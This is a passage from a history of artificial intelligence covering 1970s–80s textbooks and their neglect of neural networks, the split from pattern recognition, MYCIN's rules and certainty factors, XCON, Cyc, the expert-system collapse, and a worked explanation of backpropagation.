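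The first serious competitor to Winston's textbook was *Principles of Artificial Intelligence* (1980) by Nils Nilsson of SRI, who organised the subject around search, logic and systems of IF-THEN rules. Nilsson also knew about neural networks. He had belonged to the group that built Minos and had written a leading book on the subject, *Learning Machines* (1965), which dealt mainly with the perceptron, the adaline and similar devices.

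Elaine Rich, who had recently finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, published the third of these books, also called *Artificial Intelligence*, in 1983. It became the main rival to Winston's. Rich gave neural networks two sentences, in which she wrote that there had been many attempts to build learning programs from a random network, that "none of them have met with any degree of success", and that the book would therefore not discuss the approach further.

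Rich's verdict was too harsh if it was meant to cover every network. Widrow's single-layer units had worked well in antennas and telephone modems, although few people would have thought of a modem as a learning program. Rich's phrase "random network" suggests machines like Rosenblatt's. Rich also wrote that one of the few firm results of the field's first twenty years was that "intelligence requires knowledge". A network that starts with random connections starts with no knowledge, so it would have looked like a mistake to anyone who accepted that result, even if they had never read Minsky and Papert.

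### The textbook that did cover the perceptron

*Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* (1973), by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, is not entirely symbolic. Haigh nevertheless includes it among the seven books of the 1970s covered by a slide titled "Early Textbooks Entirely Symbolic" in *The History of AI*.

In 1973 the information theorist Thomas Cover reviewed Duda and Hart's textbook along with four other new ones on pattern recognition, the study of how machines can sort things such as letters or sounds into categories. According to Cover (1973), in *Book Reviews*, Duda and Hart give eight procedures for finding the weights of a linear discriminant function, a weighted sum that a program compares with a threshold. One of the eight is the perceptron's error-correction rule.

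They also prove that in some circumstances no classifier can do better than a weighted sum. Take the hospital again, and suppose that within each group, infected and uninfected, the three findings occur independently of one another. Let *p* be the share of infected patients who have a certain finding and *q* the share of uninfected patients who have it. If a patient has the finding, the odds of infection are multiplied by *p*/*q*, and if not, by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the final odds is a fixed number plus, for each finding that is present, a weight of

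log [ *p*(1 − *q*) / *q*(1 − *p*) ]

If 80% of infected patients and 20% of uninfected patients have a fever, the quantity in brackets is 16 and the weight for fever is log 16. The program flags a patient when the total passes a threshold, which happens when infection is more likely than not. No other rule that uses the same findings makes fewer mistakes on average.

The unit that McCulloch and Pitts had proposed as a model of a nerve cell is presented here as a statistical method, with no reference to brains. Cover called the proof one of the basic reasons for interest in threshold devices "when they were in vogue several years ago", so by 1973 even engineers thought the perceptron had gone out of fashion.

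Duda and Hart also covered the 1969 critique. They presented Minsky and Papert's results on association units confined to a small part of the retina, and then on units with a limited number of wires, mostly without proofs. None of the other four books that Cover reviewed did so. Cover admired *Perceptrons*, though he doubted that it would be of direct use to researchers. He took from it that one should ask which family of problems suits a given device, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that their devices were good for everything. This is close to how Papert wanted the book to be read in 1988.

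The seven books were therefore not all entirely symbolic, but the ones that dominated AI courses were. Duda and Hart's book is arguably not an AI textbook, since Cover, writing in a journal of information theory, reviewed it as a work on pattern recognition. It is hard to classify because AI researchers had only recently decided that pattern recognition was a different subject.

### How AI separated itself from pattern recognition

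Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, listed the either-or questions that had divided people who worked on intelligent machines. He placed several of them in the decade after 1955. The researchers whom people came to call the AI community tended to answer one way, and those in pattern recognition and cybernetics the other:

| Question | AI | Pattern recognition and cybernetics |
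|---|---|---|
| What should describe an intelligent system? | Programs that work on symbols | Continuous quantities, as in equations, networks and probabilities |
| Which tasks matter most? | Solving problems: games, theorems, puzzles | Recognising things: printed characters, speech, pictures |
| Which science should guide the work? | Psychology | Neurophysiology |
| What should the machine do? | Perform a difficult task | Learn |
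| How should it compute? | One step at a time | Many steps in parallel |

Newell thought the last question was much less contentious than the other four. The answers don't strictly depend on one another. Samuel's checkers program, for example, both played a game and learned, and someone could consistently have wanted a symbolic program that recognised speech. In the early 1960s everyone who took a mechanical approach to the mind still went to the same conferences, which Newell remembered as "one big, somewhat chaotic, scientific happening", and people combined their views in all sorts of ways. By about 1965 these combinations had mostly disappeared, and one large question had replaced the separate ones.

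Newell's explanation is that a scientist's choice of system determines which problems look solvable and which look important, and makes theories of one type almost impossible to compare with theories of another. A weighted sum, for example, is natural for recognising a letter but very awkward for proving a theorem. AI researchers also thought recognition intellectually shallow, while their opponents thought it was the foundation of intelligence and that problem-solving was an extra which machines had turned out to manage rather easily.

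The second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, held in London in 1971, decided to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition. Newell said the decision only reflected an existing separation, but it made that separation a rule. A young researcher with a new way to train a classifier now had to present it elsewhere.

Newell warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history and that many of his dates were close to guesses. But his account does not read as triumphant, and he wrote that by almost any reckoning AI and pattern recognition ought to be a single field.

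He also noted that recognition came back into AI through robotics between about 1965 and 1975, because robots have to see. This probably explains why Duda and Hart's book is on Haigh's list. Both men worked at SRI, and Hart's half of the book covers scene analysis, including how to find edges and interpret pictures of solid blocks.

### Where neural networks survived

In *Linear Separation and Learning*, an October 1968 memo that reprinted a chapter of their book, Minsky and Papert (1968) observed that relatives of the perceptron appeared in an "extensive and disorderly literature". Their examples included work on pattern recognition, on statistical decisions, on retrieving information and on learning.

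Pattern recognition was by far the largest of these. The historian Mendon-Plasek (2020), in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, describes it as a community with its own problems and its own idea of success. Most of its members had trained in electrical engineering, and they shared the problem of reading printed and handwritten characters. The rules for what makes an *A* are hard to write down, but examples are plentiful.

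In the late 1960s John Munson at SRI, with money from the US Army and Navy, tried to get a machine to read handwritten Fortran programs. A television camera turned each character into a grid of 24 by 24 black or white squares. For every character in the alphabet the machine had three units with 85 weights each, and each unit computed a weighted sum as the hospital unit does. Munson's team collected three alphabets from each of 12 people, then tried the machine on the writing of four others, where it got 80% of the characters right. So some people at SRI were still using weighted sums after their colleagues had turned to Shakey.

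Pattern recognition researchers had less prestige and freedom than researchers in the AI laboratories. ARPA funded AI researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford with few conditions. Pattern recognition happened largely in corporate laboratories such as those of Bell, IBM and Philco, often to solve a particular military problem, and many people considered it mere applied engineering. Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen, who wrote two of its founding papers in 1955, did the work in their lunch hours. Pattern recognition researchers also worried that their field was not really a discipline. They could not compare their machines, because each laboratory tested on its own data.

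Even so, they built much of the vocabulary that students of machine learning now meet early on. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, proposed that designers should assign a cost to each type of mistake and minimise the expected cost, because misreading a 4 as an asterisk does less harm than misreading it as a 9. By 1964 researchers were distinguishing between "supervised" learning, which uses examples that come with the right answers, and learning without those answers.

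Pattern recognition was a substantial field by the 1970s. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977), an anthology for engineers, opens with a survey by Laveen Kanal, who counted more than five hundred journal articles since 1968 in the English-language engineering literature alone. Kanal also noted that Nilsson's *Learning Machines* had for years been the nearest thing to a textbook, and that by 1974 there were more than half a dozen. The anthology reprints one of Rosenblatt's papers, on experiments with simulated perceptrons. Winston's AI textbook, published the same year, does not mention Rosenblatt.

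Newell's division between AI in computer science and its rivals in electrical engineering is slightly too simple, since Agrawala and Kanal both worked in the computer science department at the University of Maryland. Newell acknowledged that it was too simple, adding that computer scientists who knew traditional pattern recognition had a reputation for being interdisciplinary. Organisers could still treat a meeting of the two fields as a special occasion. The *Report of the Joint Workshop on Pattern Recognition* (Chen, 1976), whose full title also names artificial intelligence, was issued by an electrical engineering department in Massachusetts.

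Pattern recognition researchers preserved the mathematics of the single unit better than the hope of building a brain. In Mendon-Plasek's account, neural networks belonged to one branch of the field, the study of perception, while character reading was at the centre. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction and Examples*, people took up both the perceptron of the 1950s and the networks of the 1980s with enthusiasm for their links to biology and psychology, but quickly came to judge them by engineering standards.

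Neural network research found a place in psychology and in cognitive science, a new field in which psychologists, linguists and neuroscientists worked together to model the mind. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh suggests that AI's focus on symbols left room for cognitive science. David Rumelhart, a leader of the neural network revival in the 1980s, worked in a psychology department, and his collaborator Geoffrey Hinton had trained in both psychology and AI.

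### Whether there was anything to teach

Rich's stated reason for leaving networks out was that they had not worked, which is a plausible explanation. No published general method for training hidden layers was in common use, and Widrow's successes were in signal processing. Even across pattern recognition, Agrawala could name only three applications that had reached commercial use: character reading, the recognition of blood cells and the recognition of isolated spoken words. An author choosing what to put in an introductory course could reasonably have passed over networks without any hostility to them.

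But AI textbooks did not hold other topics to this standard. Haigh describes them as mostly detailed accounts of specialised systems, few of which anyone used outside carefully chosen demonstrations. Their favourite was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his 1971 thesis. It held typed conversations in English about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and it could answer questions about what it had done, point out ambiguous questions and work out what pronouns referred to. Students read extracts from its famous dialogue for decades. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that the program was never robust, even on the subject of blocks.

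An AI course with room for SHRDLU also had room for the Mark I perceptron. The perceptron convergence theorem and the parity theorem would have suited a textbook well, since they are exact, short to state and provable on a blackboard, and students could learn from them what a simple learning machine can and cannot do. Duda and Hart included the learning rule and a sketch of the critique. The shortage of results seems a good reason for giving networks only a few pages in 1977, but it does not explain why Winston, a specialist in learning and vision, gave them none. Newell's divide explains this better, since by then a learning machine made of weights belonged to another field.

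Winston and Rich had little connectionism to remove from their textbooks, because *Computers and Thought* had already left neural networks out in 1963, eight years before the first of Haigh's seven textbooks. Haigh writes that authors had "purged" connectionism from the leading textbooks by the early 1980s, but that word seems misleading because it suggests that somebody took it out. Nilsson separated the subjects by putting learning machines in one book and problem-solving in later ones, which were the books AI students bought.

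### Neural networks return as late chapters

Neural networks returned to AI textbooks in the early 1990s, a few years after backpropagation gave authors something new to explain. Rich's second edition, written with Kevin Knight and published in 1991, covers them in chapter 18 of 22, "Connectionist Models". Winston's third edition, published in 1992, covers training neural nets and perceptrons in chapters 22 and 23 of 29, among chapters on other learning methods. In both books, networks come after many chapters on search, rules and logic.

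Courses changed at about the same speed. Haigh began a computer science degree at the University of Manchester in 1991, with an updated edition of Winston as the set book. Students there practised mostly symbolic techniques, including expert systems. Students who started a year later learned about neural networks in the ordinary second-year AI courses. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave neural networks one chapter of 27 in the textbook that soon became standard.

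In 1994 Haigh helped to write a profile of Manchester's AI group. Two of its seven members worked on neural networks, and they had come from electrical engineering and physics. David Brée, the group's professor and a former student of Simon's, told the interviewers that AI had perhaps three "islands of success", and that neural nets were the most recent. Haigh saw nothing odd in this at the time, but was startled to reread it years later because he had since learned that neural networks were as old as the field.

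## How expert systems worked and why the market for them collapsed

While textbook authors were settling what AI students would learn, Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford was building symbolic programs of a kind that companies would buy. Feigenbaum, co-editor of *Computers and Thought*, believed that a program needs expert knowledge of its subject more than powerful methods of reasoning. From the late 1960s his group wrote what came to be called expert systems, programs that applied the knowledge of scientists and doctors to narrow tasks. The earliest, Dendral, worked out the likely structure of a chemical compound from its formula and mass spectrum.

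The group assumed that AI meant symbolic AI. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on its best-known program, defines the field by its "symbolic, nonalgorithmic methods of problem solving", on the grounds that most of what people know about a subject like medicine is not mathematical.

MYCIN advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and, later, meningitis. Its medical knowledge was in a rule base, a collection of IF-THEN rules like the two in the hospital example. The rule base grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978. A separate program, the inference engine, chose which rules to try and combined their conclusions. Because the engine contained no medical knowledge, the group could remove the rules and offer the rest as Emycin, a "shell" that other people could fill with rules about other subjects.

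### One diagnosis through three rules

MYCIN started from the conclusion it needed and worked back to the facts that would support it, a method called backward chaining. Three of its rules, in simplified form, were:

- RULE092: IF an organism requires therapy, THEN list the drugs that may work and choose the best.
- RULE090: IF an organism is associated with significant disease, THEN it requires therapy.
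- RULE038: IF an organism came from a normally sterile site, THEN it is probably significant.

Edward Shortliffe, who wrote MYCIN for his doctorate, describes a consultation in *Details of the Consultation System*. The engine begins with RULE092, the goal rule. It has no record of whether any organism requires therapy, so it looks up the rules that could determine this and finds RULE090. That rule depends on whether the organism is significant, which five more rules, including RULE038, help determine. To apply RULE038, the engine needs the site of the culture. No rule can infer the site, so the program prints a question for the doctor.

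Suppose the doctor answers that the culture came from the patient's blood, which is normally sterile. RULE038 now applies and marks the organism as probably significant. The engine still tries the other four rules on significance, since each may add evidence for or against. If the organism still counts as significant after that, RULE090 applies, and the engine can return to RULE092 to determine which organism it is and which drugs to recommend.

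With this method, the program rarely asked a question unless a rule needed the answer. The exceptions were some standard opening questions, which Shortliffe's group added because doctors were annoyed when the program did not ask the basic ones first. A doctor who typed WHY in reply to a question got the chain of rules behind it. Nobody could get a comparable explanation from the four numbers in the hospital unit.

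### How certainty factors combine

The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", so the group attached a number, called a certainty factor, to each conclusion. It runs from −1 (definitely false) through 0 (no evidence either way) to 1 (definitely true).

For example, one rule concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that an organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae if it is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic. If the evidence for these three conditions has certainties of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the engine takes the lowest, 0.6, as the certainty of the whole IF part and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8 to get 0.48. MYCIN treated a condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less as not established, so that it did not ask unnecessary questions based on weak evidence.

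When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties *x* and *y*, the combined certainty is

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

If two rules support the same conclusion with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, their combined support is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule removes half of the doubt left by the first. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never goes above 1.

Evidence against a conclusion caused more trouble. MYCIN originally totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring the first total to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199, just under the threshold. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which in this case gives about 0.99.

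Certainty factors measure how much the evidence *changes* a belief, not how strong the belief is afterwards, although they look like probabilities. The computer scientist David Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* shows that a positive factor *c* can be read as multiplying the odds by 1/(1 − *c*). A factor of 0.6 then multiplies the odds by 2.5, and 0.5 doubles them. Together they multiply the odds by 5, which corresponds to a factor of 0.8, as the formula gives. The resulting probability also depends on the starting chance, which MYCIN's rules did not record. Evidence of 0.8 raises a 1% chance of disease to only about 5%, but an even chance to 83%.

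Duda and Hart's textbook also multiplied odds, and taking logarithms turned the calculation into a weighted sum. On Heckerman's reading, the most celebrated symbolic program of its day weighed evidence with much the same arithmetic as a threshold unit. Like Duda and Hart's proof, it assumed that the pieces of evidence were independent, which is often untrue. If radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths but took the story from one source, the formula still counts them as three separate reports.

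Another of Heckerman's examples shows a more serious problem. One rule treats a ringing burglar alarm as strong evidence of a burglary, and another treats an earthquake as evidence that the alarm is ringing. News of an earthquake then raises the program's certainty about the alarm, which raises its certainty about a burglary. The news should instead make a burglary seem less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary does not help, because the rule would also apply when there was no reason to think the alarm had rung. A correct set of rules would need a separate rule for every combination of observations.

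This undermines the method's main attraction, which was that an expert was supposed to be able to add a rule without thinking about the others. That works for rules of logic. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, however someone came to know that they are parallel. But the conclusion to draw from an uncertain rule can depend on how its premise came to be known. Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* later recommended Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which uncertain facts depend directly on which others.

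By January 1976 Shortliffe had written a memo on the model's flaws, with five alternatives, but the group kept the original because the program was performing well. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, reports a 1979 test of how precise the certainty factors needed to be. William Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded every certainty factor in the rules to a coarser scale and ran ten meningitis cases. When they allowed only 0, a third, two thirds and 1, the recommended treatment changed in one case. When they allowed only 0, a half and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in three. One antibiotic often covers many organisms, so MYCIN could misidentify the organism and still recommend the right drug. Other subjects may lack this feature, so the result is reassuring about MYCIN but not necessarily about other expert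 systems.

### The blinded evaluation

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had used the same ten cases to compare MYCIN with doctors in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know the program's meningitis rules chose the cases, all of them difficult, from hospital records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The tenth set of prescriptions was the treatment the patients had actually received.

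Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and in a standard format. They did not know who had written each one or that one prescriber was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge thought it was either equivalent to his or her own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism was missed |
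|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the study supports the claim that it was as good as the specialists, not that it was better. Even MYCIN satisfied the judges only 65% of the time, which shows how much experts disagreed about these cases. Blinding strengthened the study, because an earlier study of blood infections had not been blind and its results were hard to interpret. It also mattered because Victor Yu, the lead researcher, had written the meningitis rules.

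No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely to treat patients, as its makers acknowledge in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, although they had given it explanations, help commands and automatic spelling correction. According to a much later workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, the obstacles were legal worries and the 30 minutes it took to type in a patient's data. Yu and colleagues had left open the questions of cost, legal implications and whether doctors would accept the system. Ted Senator (2026) argues more generally in *Implications for AI Research* that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saves little.

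### Knowledge engineering and XCON

Feigenbaum's group used the term "knowledge engineering" for the work of filling a rule base. As Haigh describes it in Communications of the ACM, the knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, drafted rules, loaded them into the engine and ran test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules back to the faulty one, asked the expert how to change it and ran the tests again. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a high-performing professional.

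The repairs could be contentious. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints emails from February 1976 in which MYCIN's developers argued over Yu's meningitis rules. Yu had given many rules certainties of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, so that several small clues together would pass the 0.2 threshold. Clancey objected that nobody could weigh such a clue without considering the whole case. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without harming the system's performance. At the time, the program had a few hundred rules and its developers worked together.

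XCON, originally called R1, was the system that persuaded industry to use expert systems. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts and had to turn each customer's order into a complete configuration that the factory could build. XCON did this by forward chaining, which means it started from the order and applied whichever rules matched. The first release had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, and nearly every textbook or magazine article on expert systems reported that XCON had cut months from delivery times.

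Keeping the rules up to date became a burden. Cardon and colleagues call the mature XCON a "cathedral of rules", and Vayre (2022), in *Artificial intelligence: between science and the market*, puts its maintenance at more than $2 million a year. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems. If DEC's claimed savings were even roughly right, XCON was still an excellent investment. But few of the firms that hoped to copy DEC had its technical staff or its volume of orders.

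### Cyc and Dreyfus's objection

Expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edge of their subject and lacked common sense. Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, set out to supply it. His project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), aimed to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. An industrial consortium, formed in response to Japanese competition, paid for the work until 1994, when a private company took over. Cyc has grown to about 30 million rules, but it has not achieved Lenat's goal, partly because it proved impossible to write a single consistent body of common sense.

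The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been predicting this sort of failure since the 1960s. He argued that people get by in everyday life through bodily skill and a shared background of practices that nobody has put into words, and that no list of facts can replace them. *Mind over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, extended the argument to expertise. It argued that beginners follow rules, but experts who have seen thousands of cases recognize what a situation calls for without consulting rules. When a knowledge engineer presses experts for rules, they fall back on the ones they learned as beginners, so a program built from those rules may become competent but never expert.

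Vayre's account of Robert Wilensky's laboratory at Berkeley, where Dreyfus taught, illustrates the criticism. Joe Faletti, one of Wilensky's students, wrote a program that planned everyday errands such as fetching the newspaper. For the program to include putting on a coat in bad weather, Faletti had to specify that rain is wet, that it is good to be dry and that coats keep the rain off.

MYCIN's ratings are the best evidence against Dreyfus. Specialist judges rated its few hundred rules as equal to specialists at choosing antibiotics, a hard task. This seems to refute the claim that rules can never reach expert level, at least for that task. But MYCIN worked from a written summary, so somebody had already examined the patient and decided which findings to record, and much of a doctor's unspoken skill goes into that. Dreyfus looks right about Cyc and the brittleness of expert systems, but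 wrong about narrow tasks where people can write down the relevant facts.

### Why the market collapsed

By 1985 companies were spending roughly $1 billion a year on expert systems. Peter Hart, who had started an expert-system company with Richard Duda, recalled that new firms seemed to appear every week. Governments also invested. Feigenbaum campaigned for public money by warning that Japan's Fifth Generation computer project threatened American industry. In 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) launched its Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles.

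The tools did not sell for long. Most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting the knowledge, so customers wanted systems that already contained it, but vendors were offering empty shells. Expert systems were meant to replace specialists, but firms that bought a shell had to hire new ones to maintain the program, at wages driven up by a shortage. Haigh contrasts these tools with relational databases, which also went from university prototypes to start-up companies but became standard in business.

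The hardware business failed separately. MIT researchers had founded two companies to sell expensive workstations designed to run LISP. Sun and Apollo had far more customers to pay for the development of their general-purpose machines, which overtook the LISP workstations. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle and soon redirected its computing research from logical reasoning to high-performance numerical work. Senator notes that rule processing survived as a feature of Oracle and other database systems.

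All of this would hold even if Dreyfus was wrong about the mind. If engineers did think entirely in rules, DEC would still have had to revise its expert system's rules whenever it changed its products.

### Whether this was the only AI winter

In 1984 Drew McDermott told a conference panel that Strategic Computing might fail, start-ups might close, and researchers might rename their projects to get funding. He said some people called this an "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. By the end of the decade much of what he described was happening.

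Senator, like many writers, counts an earlier winter in the mid-1970s. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that this winter never happened, because the AI research community grew steadily through that decade despite some famous criticism. He thinks the later slump lasted about twenty years. References to artificial intelligence in Google's collection of English-language books peaked in the 1980s and had fallen to less than a third of that level by 2010. No one won a Turing Award for AI between 1995 and 2010.

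The evidence for a real collapse in the late 1980s is strong, but the word counts probably make it look longer than it was, because researchers avoided the term "AI" in funding proposals, as McDermott had predicted, and continued their work under other names. Haigh himself cautions that the decline may not apply to countries outside the United States and Britain, and that AI remained a resilient subject in universities. The ACM's 1991 curriculum, published after the market had declined, included required hours of AI.

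The slump still weakened symbolic AI's strongest claim, that it was the approach that worked. It also gave symbolic researchers their own reason to take up learning. If extracting rules from people was the slow part of building an expert system, a program that found the rules in data would remove the bottleneck. The main American AI conference grouped machine learning with knowledge acquisition as early as 1987. Most neural-network researchers had never presented their work as AI, so they had less to lose when the name fell out of favour.

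## How backpropagation trained networks with hidden layers

In the 1960s, Widrow's students and the SRI group had failed to find a way to train networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), working in San Diego and Pittsburgh, solved this problem in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a report issued in September 1985, while companies were still buying expert systems. Their method, which soon became known as backpropagation, needs no mathematics beyond the chain rule of elementary calculus.

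### A network that computes exclusive-or

A network of three threshold units can compute exclusive-or, which a single unit cannot. Two hidden units, A and B, each receive both inputs with weights of 1. A has a threshold of 1, so it fires when at least one input is on. B has a threshold of 2, so it fires only when both are on. The output unit has a weight of 1 from A, a weight of −1 from B, and a threshold of 1.

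| Inputs | A | B | Output unit's total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two cases that need the answer 1 lie at opposite corners of the square of inputs, but in both, hidden unit A is on and hidden unit B is off. The output unit therefore receives the same signals for both cases, and one straight line can separate them from the cases that need the answer 0.

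Suppose the weights start out wrong, and the network outputs 1 when both inputs are on. The output should have been 0, but nobody knows what A and B should have done. Perhaps A should have stayed off, or B should have come on, or both were right and the output unit gave B too little weight. Rosenblatt's rule cannot determine which correction to make, because it requires a right answer for every unit it corrects. Trying small changes to the weights does not help much either, because a unit's output changes only when its total input crosses the threshold. Raising one of B's weights from 0.3 to 0.4 may leave every output unchanged, even if the change is in the right direction.

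### How the error reaches the hidden weights

Backpropagation replaces the threshold with a smooth curve, the sigmoid:

*s*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The logistic function *s* rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the total input *x* is 0. Its slope is *s*(1 − *s*), which is easy to calculate from the unit's own output. A small change in any weight now makes a small change in the network's output, and calculus gives the size of that change.

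Let *v*ᵢ be an input, *a*ᵢⱼ the weight from that input to hidden unit *j*, *h*ⱼ that hidden unit's output, *b*ⱼ the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit, *o* the final output and *t* the right answer. The error is ½(*t* − *o*)². Training should change each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the weight's effect on the error.

The weights into the output unit are the easy part. Raising *b*ⱼ slightly raises the output unit's total by *h*ⱼ times as much. That raises *o* by *o*(1 − *o*) times as much again, and the error then changes by −(*t* − *o*) times the change in *o*. The chain rule says to multiply these effects. Collecting the parts that belong to the output unit gives it an error signal *δ*:

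*δ* = (*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*)

change in *b*ⱼ = *η* × *δ* × *h*ⱼ

This is Rosenblatt's rule with *δ* in place of (*t* − *o*).

A change in the hidden weight *a*ᵢⱼ has further to travel. It alters the hidden unit's total in proportion to *v*ᵢ, then the hidden unit's output in proportion to the slope *h*ⱼ(1 − *h*ⱼ), then the output unit's total in proportion to *b*ⱼ, and from there on the effects are the ones already worked out. So the hidden unit gets an error signal of its own:

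*δ*ⱼ = *δ* × *b*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ(1 − *h*ⱼ)

change in *a*ᵢⱼ = *η* × *δ*ⱼ × *v*ᵢ

Backpropagation calculates each hidden unit's share of the error. That share depends on the strength of the unit's connection to the output unit, and the error signal travels back along the same connection. If there are several output units, the hidden unit adds up the signals from all of them. If there are more hidden layers, the same step repeats for each one.

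Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would give the same numbers, but a network with 18,000 weights would need 18,000 extra runs for each example. Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out that the backward pass takes about as much computation as one forward pass, however many weights there are.

*Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation*, a chapter from a handbook of exercises on such networks, explains that backpropagation joins two ideas from around 1960. Widrow's rule reduced a squared error step by step, but for units that output a weighted sum of their inputs. Stacking such units gains nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Rosenblatt's units do gain from stacking, but their threshold function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so it has no usable slope.

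### One pass with numbers

This example uses a network of the same shape, with both inputs on and a right answer of 0. To keep the arithmetic short, *η* is 1 and the thresholds stay at 0, though in practice training adjusts them too. A's weights from the two inputs are 0.6 and 0.4, and B's are 0.3 and −0.3. The output unit's weights are 1 from A and −1 from B.

The forward pass gives:

- A: total 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, output 0.731
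- B: total 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, output 0.5
- output unit: total 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231, output 0.558

The backward pass gives the error signals:

- output unit: (0 − 0.558) × 0.558 × 0.442 = −0.138
- A: −0.138 × 1 × 0.731 × 0.269 = −0.027
- B: −0.138 × (−1) × 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.034

Each weight then changes by the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the signal that came through it.

| Weight | Before | Change | After |
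|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 0.600 | −0.027 | 0.573 |
| Second input to A | 0.400 | −0.027 | 0.373 |
| First input to B | 0.300 | +0.034 | 0.334 |
| Second input to B | −0.300 | +0.034 | −0.266 |
| A to output | 1.000 | −0.101 | 0.899 |
| B to output | −1.000 | −0.069 | −1.069 |

The output was too high. Because A raises the output and B lowers it, backpropagation reduces A's incoming weights and increases B's. With the new weights, the same inputs give 0.524 instead of 0.558, a little closer to 0.

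The handbook takes students through a whole training run on a network with this layout. The error hardly falls during the first 30 passes through the four cases because the signals reaching the hidden units are so small. After about 210 passes, one hidden unit behaves like an OR unit. The other then starts to respond when both inputs are on, and the error drops quickly. Before the 300th pass, the network has solved the problem with an OR unit and an AND unit, as in the hand-set network.

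### What the method could not promise

Backpropagation has no guarantee like the perceptron convergence theorem. It always changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error, so it can get stuck at a local minimum, where the error is not the lowest possible. It also fails if all the weights start equal, because the hidden units then receive identical corrections and can never learn to do different things. Starting with small random weights prevents this.

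The serious worry was that training would get stuck in local minima, and Rumelhart and colleagues answered it with experiments, not a proof. They trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and training got stuck twice. Both times the network had two hidden units and output 0.5 for two of the four input cases, and more training did not help. Another run took 558 passes through the four cases, or 2,232 steps, the number Papert remarked on. They also trained networks on parity with up to eight inputs, and training produced the solution with one counting unit for each input.

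From tests like these they concluded that local minima were irrelevant in a wide variety of tasks. That was a bold claim to base on networks with a handful of units, but it has held up well as networks have grown.

### Who discovered it

Several people had the idea of backpropagation earlier or independently. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described in his master's thesis an efficient way to trace how rounding errors at each step of a computation affect its result. His method applies the chain rule backwards, as backpropagation does, but he was not writing about neural networks. Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis, "though almost no one read it", according to From Gears to Genius' *Neural Networks Reborn*, an online history. In 1985 David Parker derived a similar rule, which he called learning-logic, and Yann LeCun worked on a related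 scheme in France. Rumelhart and his two colleagues, who are commonly credited with inventing backpropagation in 1986, acknowledged both Parker and LeCun in their report.

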